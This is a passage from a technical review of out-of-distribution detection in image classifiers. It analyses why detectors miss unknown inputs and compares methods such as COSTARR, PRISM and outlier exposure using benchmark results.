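Many misses have a different cause. Li and colleagues tested photographs of striped surfaces, a class from the textures collection, and found that the networks were as confident about them as about known pictures. Every uncertainty score they tried was close to chance at telling the two apart. Removing all the ambiguous known pictures would not help much here, because the networks would still be as confident about the stripes as about the clear pictures that remain. Across 14 networks and the three unknown collections, a detector based on softmax confidence that accepted 95% of known pictures also accepted an average of 66.5% of unknown ones.

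They report even higher rates, up to 96%, for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In one of the two tests, however, the "unknown" sentence pairs had the same three labels as the training data and differed only in the type of text, so these results are less relevant to unknown classes.

#### More known data and other remedies

Other experiments by Li and colleagues give indirect evidence about the causes by changing the training or the detector. In one, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the number of training pictures grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection of unknown inputs got worse.

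Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity to measure, because unlimited data from the known classes would eliminate uncertainty about the weights, but unknown classes would still exist. This is a good argument against using uncertainty about the weights of a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but it does not apply to uncertainty about whether a furry animal with a long snout belongs to any known class. In Young's terms, reducing that uncertainty requires data from a different source.

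The result also doesn't show that more data makes detection worse in general, because the features were kept fixed and more data might have improved them. The Bayesian layer lost only its advantage over an ordinary last layer, whose performance it approached.

If two scores miss different pictures, combining them should work better than using either alone. Adding the softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis score helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. We would expect this if the features of many unknown pictures overlap with those of known ones, since both scores depend on the same features.

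Li and colleagues also gave a network an extra class for unknown objects. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and pictures of cups and skyscrapers served as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. It had learned to recognise objects as unknown only if they were like its examples.

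In another test, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 to be uncertain about a large set of pictures from outside that dataset. This improved detection of most unknown collections, but not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on altered or unfamiliar pictures of known classes by over 10%. Uncertainty about the label is hard to separate from uncertainty about whether the object is known when the same class probabilities have to represent both.

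Detectors that model the images themselves don't need class probabilities, but their designers must still decide which differences between images matter. Li and colleagues tried a diffusion model, which learns to restore images after noise has been added. Although the model was trained only on ImageNet, it often restored noisy textures accurately, so its restoration error was useless for detecting them. The same error worked reasonably well for detecting iNaturalist images.

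### Sorting uncertain predictions by cause

The methods so far divide an average error among causes. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, instead try to assign a cause to each prediction that an uncertainty score has flagged. They compare the features of the input with those of labelled pictures, using a similarity that is high for nearby features and falls towards zero with distance. This gives three categories:

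- An input is an outlier if its average similarity to the training pictures is lower than that of any training picture.
- It is a boundary case if its features resemble those of pictures that the network correctly assigned to a different class from the one it now predicts.
- It is a likely misclassification if its features resemble those of pictures that the network wrongly assigned to the class it now predicts.

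Suppose the network classifies an unclear digit as a 4. The digit is a boundary case if its features are close to those of correctly classified 9s, and a likely misclassification if they are close to those of 9s that the network misclassified as 4s. It can be both. For the last two categories, Sun and colleagues use pictures held back from training, because a network may make very few mistakes on its training data.

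They tested the method on Dirty-MNIST, with blended digits as the boundary cases and pictures of clothes as the outliers. They also built a similar dataset by blending photographs from CIFAR-10, with handwritten digits as the outliers. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of assignments that are correct with the share of cases found and have a maximum of 1.

| Category | Dirty-MNIST | Blended CIFAR-10 |
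|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Boundary case | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Likely misclassification | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The outliers were easy to find. Two standard outlier detectors also identified nearly all the clothing images, and the handwritten digits added to CIFAR-10 had an artificial border to make them the right size. The boundary cases were synthetic too, so the test did not measure how the method would handle naturally ambiguous photographs.

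Sun and colleagues then used the categories to compare uncertainty scores. Of the 5% of test pictures that a deep ensemble was most uncertain about, almost all were outliers, but dropout put some outliers among its most certain predictions. These pictures could be identified as outliers from their features, so the dropout score, rather than feature overlap, is probably why they would be missed.

The method cannot explain the misses that matter most here. A dog with the features of a cat is not an outlier by this definition, and it does not resemble a truck or a known mistake, so it would get no category. Its confident prediction would not normally be flagged anyway. The outlier rule is also lenient. If a feature is normally distributed, the most extreme of 1,000 training pictures will usually lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. More than half of an unknown class centred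 at three standard deviations would then not count as outliers.

Unknown inputs between known classes cause a different mistake. The pushchairs have features close to those of correctly recognised trucks and cats, so the method would classify them as boundary cases. Sun and colleagues associate such cases with aleatoric uncertainty, but a photograph of a pushchair may be clear.

### What a sound attribution needs

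To attribute missed detections to ambiguity, one needs people's judgements of how ambiguous the pictures are, a classifier trained with the unknown class among its labels, and a comparison of the two on the same missed pictures. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the known classes, set the detector to accept 95% of known pictures, and collect the unknown pictures that it accepts.
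2. Ask several people to label these pictures, mixed with known pictures and with unknown pictures that the detector caught. They choose from the names of all the classes, known and unknown.
3. Train a second network on labelled pictures of all the classes. Each missed picture must stay out of the training data of the network that judges it, which one can arrange by dividing the pictures into several parts and training once for each part.
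4. Compare the people's labels with the second network's prediction for each missed picture.

| People's labels | Second network | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the unknown class | Correct | The picture is clear, and the original features or score caused the miss |
| They agree on the unknown class | Wrong | The second network had too little data or training |
| They disagree | Wrong | Input overlap |
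| They disagree | Correct | The picture contains a detail that people overlook, or the network exploits a difference between the collections |
| They agree on a known class | Either | The test label is faulty |

Training a new last layer on the old features can show whether those features or the score caused the missed detections among the pictures in the first row.

We need to compare people and the second network on the same pictures, because averages over separate sets would not show how often both fail on the same picture. Suppose people disagree about 100 of 1,000 missed pictures and the second network also gets 100 wrong. If these are the same 100 pictures, input overlap probably explains a tenth of the misses. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, we would expect only about ten pictures in common, and most of the failures would have other explanations.

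The pictures the detector caught serve as a comparison. If people disagree on 15% of the missed pictures and 15% of the caught ones, ambiguity does not explain why the detector missed some and caught others.

The people's labels would also let researchers measure the contribution of class overlap, which Pearce and colleagues could not separate from extrapolation. They would remove the known pictures on which people disagree, reset the threshold to accept 95% of the rest, and count the misses again. If the detector accepts 60% of unknown pictures before the removal and 45% after it, ambiguous known pictures account for 15 of the 60 percentage points. Removing these pictures would not improve a detector in use, because it would still receive ambiguous known inputs.

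None of the studies described here does all three things. Pearce and colleagues use neither human judgements nor a classifier trained on the unknown classes. Sun and colleagues know which pictures are ambiguous only because those pictures are artificial blends. Krumpl and colleagues judged many of the missed pictures ambiguous, but did not check this by collecting ratings or training a second classifier.

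Li and colleagues come closest to measuring how much each cause contributes. They train an oracle on labelled unknown pictures, though only from fixed features, and use human labels to find ambiguous known pictures. But they don't have people label the unknown pictures that the oracle gets wrong. Collecting those labels for the largest network would show how much of its remaining error on ImageNet-OOD comes from pictures that people also find ambiguous.

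## What better features, more data and example outliers change

If a different score or a better-trained network catches a photograph that the original detector missed, input overlap did not cause the miss. If the photograph is still missed, that is much weaker evidence that overlap was the cause, and the same is true when retraining on labelled examples fails.

Benchmarks report averages rather than results for individual pictures, which makes the test harder to interpret. The AUROC also rises when a detector gives ambiguous known pictures lower OOD scores, even if the scores of unknown pictures stay the same. In that case the remedy has reduced false alarms caused by class overlap, which is aleatoric.

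### Pre-training

A network trained only on cats, trucks and airplanes doesn't need to retain information about snout length, but one first trained on a thousand kinds of object probably does retain it. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan made an early case for such pre-training in 2021. According to *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023), their work showed that transformers pre-trained on large datasets could considerably improve detection of unknown inputs, both for images and for other kinds of data.

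Without such features, changing the score may improve detection only slightly. Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 78.5%, and the best of the other 22 detectors reached 79.3%.

Near-OOD inputs are still hard for current networks. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested eleven detectors on eleven public networks trained to classify ImageNet. The best detector averaged 82.0% on the near-OOD collections and 93.8% on the far-OOD ones. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) report results on NINCO, a near-OOD collection that its creators checked for pictures of known classes. Softmax confidence scored 76.8% with a ResNet-50 and 83.5% with Hiera-H, a much newer network. Hiera-H was trained only on ImageNet pictures, so the improvement came from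 its design and training method. Some of the improvement may come from greater certainty about known pictures.

Sivaprasad and Fritz report results for networks pre-trained on a different dataset. In their hardest benchmark, one CIFAR-10 class is known and the unknown class is the CIFAR-100 class that is hardest to distinguish from it, such as wolves when the known class is dogs. Two methods that start from pre-trained features reached 76.8% and 89.4%, so the result depends heavily on how a method uses those features. Sivaprasad and Fritz also cite evidence that richer features eventually stop helping, because they make a detector less sensitive to anomalies. This fits the finding by Li, Lu and colleagues that irrelevant directions can hide a useful difference.

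ImageNet includes wolves, so networks pre-trained on it have already seen this "unknown" class, and the benchmark does not measure how well they would recognise something new. It can still be used to test why networks confuse wolves with dogs. If having seen wolves lets a network tell them from dogs, the photographs must contain features that distinguish the two.

### Information that the class scores discard

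The long-snouted dogs in the two-feature example went undetected because the class scores did not use a feature that was still available. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that this happens throughout real networks. Most weights for each class are small, because a feature that matters for one class is often irrelevant to others. An unknown object may therefore have very unusual values for features with small weights and still get a high score. They call this the attenuation hypothesis.

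Their detector, COSTARR, uses the features both before and after the weights have reduced them:

1. Take the class *j* with the highest score, and multiply each feature by that class's weight for it. This gives a list of products, one per feature, whose sum is essentially the class score.
2. Join the features and the products into one long vector.
3. Compute the cosine between this vector and its average over the correctly classified training pictures of class *j*, then rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
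4. Multiply the result by the class score, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A low final value marks the input as unknown.

In the two-feature example, a typical cat has fur 2 and snout 0, and a typical dog has fur 2 and snout 3. If the "cat" score gives fur a weight of 2 and the snout a weight of 0, the products are 4 and 0 for both animals, so their class scores are equal. The joined vectors are (2, 0, 4, 0) for the cat and (2, 3, 4, 0) for the dog. Their cosine is 0.83, which step 3 converts to a result of 0.92 for the dog, compared with 1 for the cat. The snout lowers the dog's result even though its weight in the "cat" score is 0.

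Rabinowitz and colleagues show the same effect for one ImageNet class in Hiera-H. Forty known pictures averaged a class score of 8.96, and the unknown pictures most confidently assigned to that class averaged 8.14. With COSTARR, the averages were 0.65 and 0.37.

The next table compares AUROC on NINCO. The last column shows the new score's improvement over softmax confidence as a share of the gap between softmax confidence's AUROC and a perfect 1.

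| Network | Softmax confidence | COSTARR | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.768 | 0.816 | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.799 | 0.863 | 32% |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.831 | 0.875 | 26% |
| ViT-H | 0.828 | 0.896 | 40% |
| Hiera-H | 0.835 | 0.907 | 44% |

Both columns use the same networks and features, so neither input overlap nor feature overlap can explain the part of the gap that COSTARR closes. Either the old scoring method failed to use a difference in the features, or it gave ambiguous pictures of known classes too high an OOD score. The table doesn't show which.

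#### Whether the small weights are to blame

Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones matter. Their measure here is stricter than AUROC, because a known picture counts as a success only if the network also classifies it correctly. These are the results on NINCO:

| Version | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
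| Products only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the class score | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

If the hypothesis is right, the products alone should do badly, because the small weights have already suppressed the useful features. They do badly on ResNet-50, but on Hiera-H they account for most of the improvement over softmax confidence, and adding the features gives almost no further improvement.

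A likely reason is that the products still list each feature separately, while the class score adds them up. If fur and ears each normally contribute 3 to the "cat" score, an animal with twice the fur and no ears also scores 6. Comparing the list with the class average reveals the difference without restoring any suppressed feature. The results therefore support the claim that class scores discard useful information, but they are weaker evidence that small weights are the main reason.

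### Content that a network cannot explain

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis implies that a detector will miss an unknown object that has enough familiar features, whatever else the picture contains. Sivaprasad and Fritz try to measure that other content directly. They work on anomaly detection, which usually has one known class, called normal, and treats everything else as an anomaly.

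They use a B-cos network, a design whose whole calculation for an input *x* reduces to a single linear map *W*(*x*). Training pushes this map to line up with the parts of the input that produce the output, so *W*(*x*) can serve as an explanation of the decision. The novelty score is

1 − cos(*W*(*x*), *x*),

which is high when much of the input does not line up with the explanation. To this they add a familiarity score, the summed distance from the input's features to those of the two nearest training pictures.

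For similar classes such as dogs and wolves, Sivaprasad and Fritz compute the novelty score on the activations of a late layer, because single pixels don't distinguish these classes. Scratches on a factory product, by contrast, are visible in the pixels. To choose the layer, a user therefore has to know roughly what kind of anomaly to expect.

The table shows how detection changed for five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes when they added the novelty score:

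| Known class | Unknown class | Familiarity only | With novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Bird | Kangaroo | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Deer | Kangaroo | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cat | Rabbit | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Truck | Pick-up truck | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Changing only the score made wolves easier to detect, even though they look very similar to dogs. This is good evidence that the network already represented differences between dogs and many of the missed wolves. The same change did not make pick-up trucks easier to detect. The class definitions may be at fault, since the boundary between "truck" and "pick-up truck" is unclear, but the failure of one score does not prove this.

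Sivaprasad and Fritz also report that the novelty score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40%. This figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the best threshold for each class using the test results, which would not be available when the classifier is in use.

### Combining several layers

If an early layer responds to the snout and a later one drops it, a detector could recover the difference by reading the early layer. Krumpl and colleagues built a detector, PRISM, that reads layers at several depths. It averages each layer's activations over all positions in the picture, scales the resulting vector to length 1 and joins the vectors from all the layers. It then finds the 512 directions in which the joined vectors of the known pictures vary most, and computes two quantities for a new input:

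- the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean within those 512 directions;
- the squared length of whatever part of the vector lies outside them.

The OOD score is the product of the two. Everything is fitted to known pictures only.

Averaged over large benchmarks of natural, medical and industrial images, the distance alone had an AUROC of 92.2%, the part outside the 512 directions 88.6%, and their product 93.5%. Mahalanobis++, a similar distance method that uses only the last hidden layer, reached 88.4%. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the scaling to length 1, PRISM's AUROC fell to 87.9%, presumably because layers with large activations then outweighed the other layers.

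The average hides a large difference between near and far inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the AUROCs were:

| Unknown collection | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis++ (last layer) | PRISM (several layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 78.5% | 71.7% | 70.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 82.1% | 76.5% | 77.7% |
| Textures (far) | 77.6% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Handwritten digits (far) | 75.6% | 82.4% | 92.4% |

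Additional layers helped greatly with textures and digits but hardly at all with new classes of ordinary photographs, where both distance methods did worse than softmax confidence. On ImageNet, PRISM also did worse than an older distance method on SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD collections (68.8% against 75.5%).

These failures could occur even if the photographs were unambiguous. Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, which vary widely among known pictures. If the snout is one of thousands of differences included in the distance, it may have too little effect to change the result. A detector trained on examples of dogs could learn to give the snout more weight, but PRISM has no such examples.

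### Training on example outliers

Outlier exposure supplies the missing examples. During training, the network gets labelled pictures of the known classes together with unlabelled pictures of other things, the outliers. In its usual form for classifiers, the loss for a known picture *x* with label *y* and an outlier *x*′ is

−log *p*_y(*x*) + *λ* · [−(1/*K*) Σₖ log *p*ₖ(*x*′)],

where *K* is the number of known classes and *λ* sets the importance of the outliers. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is lowest when the network divides the outlier's probability evenly among the classes.

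For the dog from the introduction, with probabilities of 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002, the bracket is 3.73, compared with 1.10 for an even split over three classes. If the dog is one of the outliers, training will therefore reduce its "cat" probability. To do this without harming the classification of cats, the network has to learn a feature that distinguishes the two animals. Training thus changes the features as well as the probabilities, and success on new pictures of dogs would rule out input overlap.

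The network only has to distinguish the known classes from the example outliers in its training data. If those outliers are dogs and foxes, snout length may be enough, and the network will probably detect wolves too, but this won't help it detect a flat-faced animal of an unknown kind. Li, Lu and colleagues found such limits with a large set of outliers and with an added "other" class. Lee and Kang cite *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* for evidence that the advantage of outlier exposure diminishes on larger benchmarks.

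Artificial outliers have the same limitation. Sivaprasad and Fritz trained networks to separate each known class from pictures produced by a diffusion model that had only partly learned to imitate that class. As training progressed, the networks became better at this task and at detecting lizards, but worse at detecting pick-up trucks. Learning to recognise the artificial outliers evidently led some networks to features that were less useful for detecting real ones.

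*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes its outliers from the known pictures. The last convolutional layer gives a separate vector for each region of a picture. If the network assigns a region a very low probability of the correct class, such as below 0.1 for CIFAR-10, the method treats that region as background. Further training shortens these regions' vectors when they exceed a set length. The feature vectors of real unknown pictures also became shorter, which tends to lower their softmax confidence. This should help with an unknown object in front of familiar branches or grass. It is less likely to help when the object itself has familiar fur and ears. The test collections, which included house numbers, textures and scenery, did not cover that case.

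### Recognising the collection instead of the novelty

A detector trained on example outliers may learn to recognise the collection they came from. Researchers usually test such a detector on new pictures from the same collection, which checks whether it has memorised individual pictures but not whether it would work on other unknown classes.

Lee and Kang measured the difference. They fitted detectors to known pictures and example outliers, and tested each on the same pictures under two protocols. In the first, the outliers came from the collection that also supplied the unknown test pictures. In the second, they came from all the other collections in the benchmark. The study used the eleven ImageNet networks with five unknown collections, and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100 with six unknown collections. The average AUROCs were:

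| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, other collections | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Weights for 13 summary measurements | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Weights for all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, fitting all the features seemed to add 9.8 points, but the gain was only 2.5 points on a new collection of unknown pictures. On CIFAR-100, it seemed to add 13.7 points but led to a loss of 6.1 on a new collection. The ImageNet detector accepted 5% of unknown pictures from the collection it was fitted to and 35% of those from a new one (FPR@95). The CIFAR-100 detector accepted 26% and 80%, respectively.

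Tuning a single constant did not cause the problem. When Lee and Kang chose one using the collection the benchmark sets aside for tuning, the results under the two protocols differed by at most 0.02 points. COSTARR and PRISM compute their scores without fitting anything to unknown pictures, so their AUROCs are not inflated this way.

#### What the detectors learned

Lee and Kang ran a further experiment to identify what the fitted detectors were using. For each picture, they computed the distance from its features to the mean of every known class. One detector received these distances in a fixed order of classes, and the other received them sorted from smallest to largest. Only the first could learn, for example, that the pictures in one collection tend to lie near "daisy". On ImageNet, the first detector's AUROC was 8.3 points higher for the collection it was fitted to than for a new one,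 compared with 3.1 points for the second. On CIFAR-100, the differences were 16.8 and 6.8 points.

The number of adjustable parameters mattered much less. Increasing it from 13 to about 540,000, with the same 13 measurements as input, widened the gap between the two protocols by only 1.6 points.

Lee and Kang also derive a formula for detectors that use a weighted sum of features. Let Δ be the shift from the average known picture to the average picture of the new collection, measured relative to the spread of the features. Let *θ* be the angle between this shift and the corresponding one for the collections used in fitting. The separation lost by fitting to the other collections is

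‖Δ‖ (1 − cos *θ*).

If the shift has length 2 and the training outliers lie in the same direction, the AUROC is 0.92. It falls to 0.76 when the angle between them is 60 degrees, and to 0.50 at 90 degrees. The benefit of example outliers therefore depends on whether they differ from the known classes in the same way as the later unknowns. Across 274 combinations of networks and detector inputs, the gap predicted by the formula had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gap. Outlier exposure also changes the features, so the formula applies to it only by analogy.

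#### Diagnosis and deployment need different tests

The second protocol is the right one for estimating how a detector will perform in use. The first is more informative for finding the cause of missed detections, because it shows whether the features differ at all between the known and unknown pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues used their oracle in the same way.

With all features, the first protocol gave an average AUROC of 98.91% on ImageNet. Even if one of the five collections accounted for the whole shortfall from 100%, its AUROC would be about 94.5%. Feature overlap therefore seems to explain only a small part of what ordinary detectors miss in these collections, provided that the fitted detectors used differences between the objects and not differences in how people collected the pictures. The CIFAR-100 result was lower, at 94.51%, so one difficult collection there could have much more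 overlap.

### A near-chance result with another explanation

A detector's AUROC can be close to 50% even when the two collections are distinguishable. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.7% for a detector called UFCOD, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown. UFCOD adds increasing amounts of noise to the input and uses a diffusion model to predict that noise. It summarises the predictions in two numbers, their total squared size and their total squared change from one noise level to the next, and compares these with the numbers for about 100 known pictures.

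The same detector reached 95.1% when the unknown images were house numbers and averaged 93.7% over twelve pairs of datasets, so the method generally works. It fails on a pair whose images are similar in style and differ mainly in the objects they show.

But on that pair, Krumpl and colleagues measured 87.2% for softmax confidence and 89.9% for a method based on the nearest training pictures, both with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The photographs must therefore contain far more information for telling known classes from unknown ones than UFCOD uses. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, and reducing them to two numbers can easily lose the difference between a dog and a wolf. Neither the 54.7% nor the remaining gap between 89.9% and a perfect score measures how much of the difficulty comes from ambiguous pictures.
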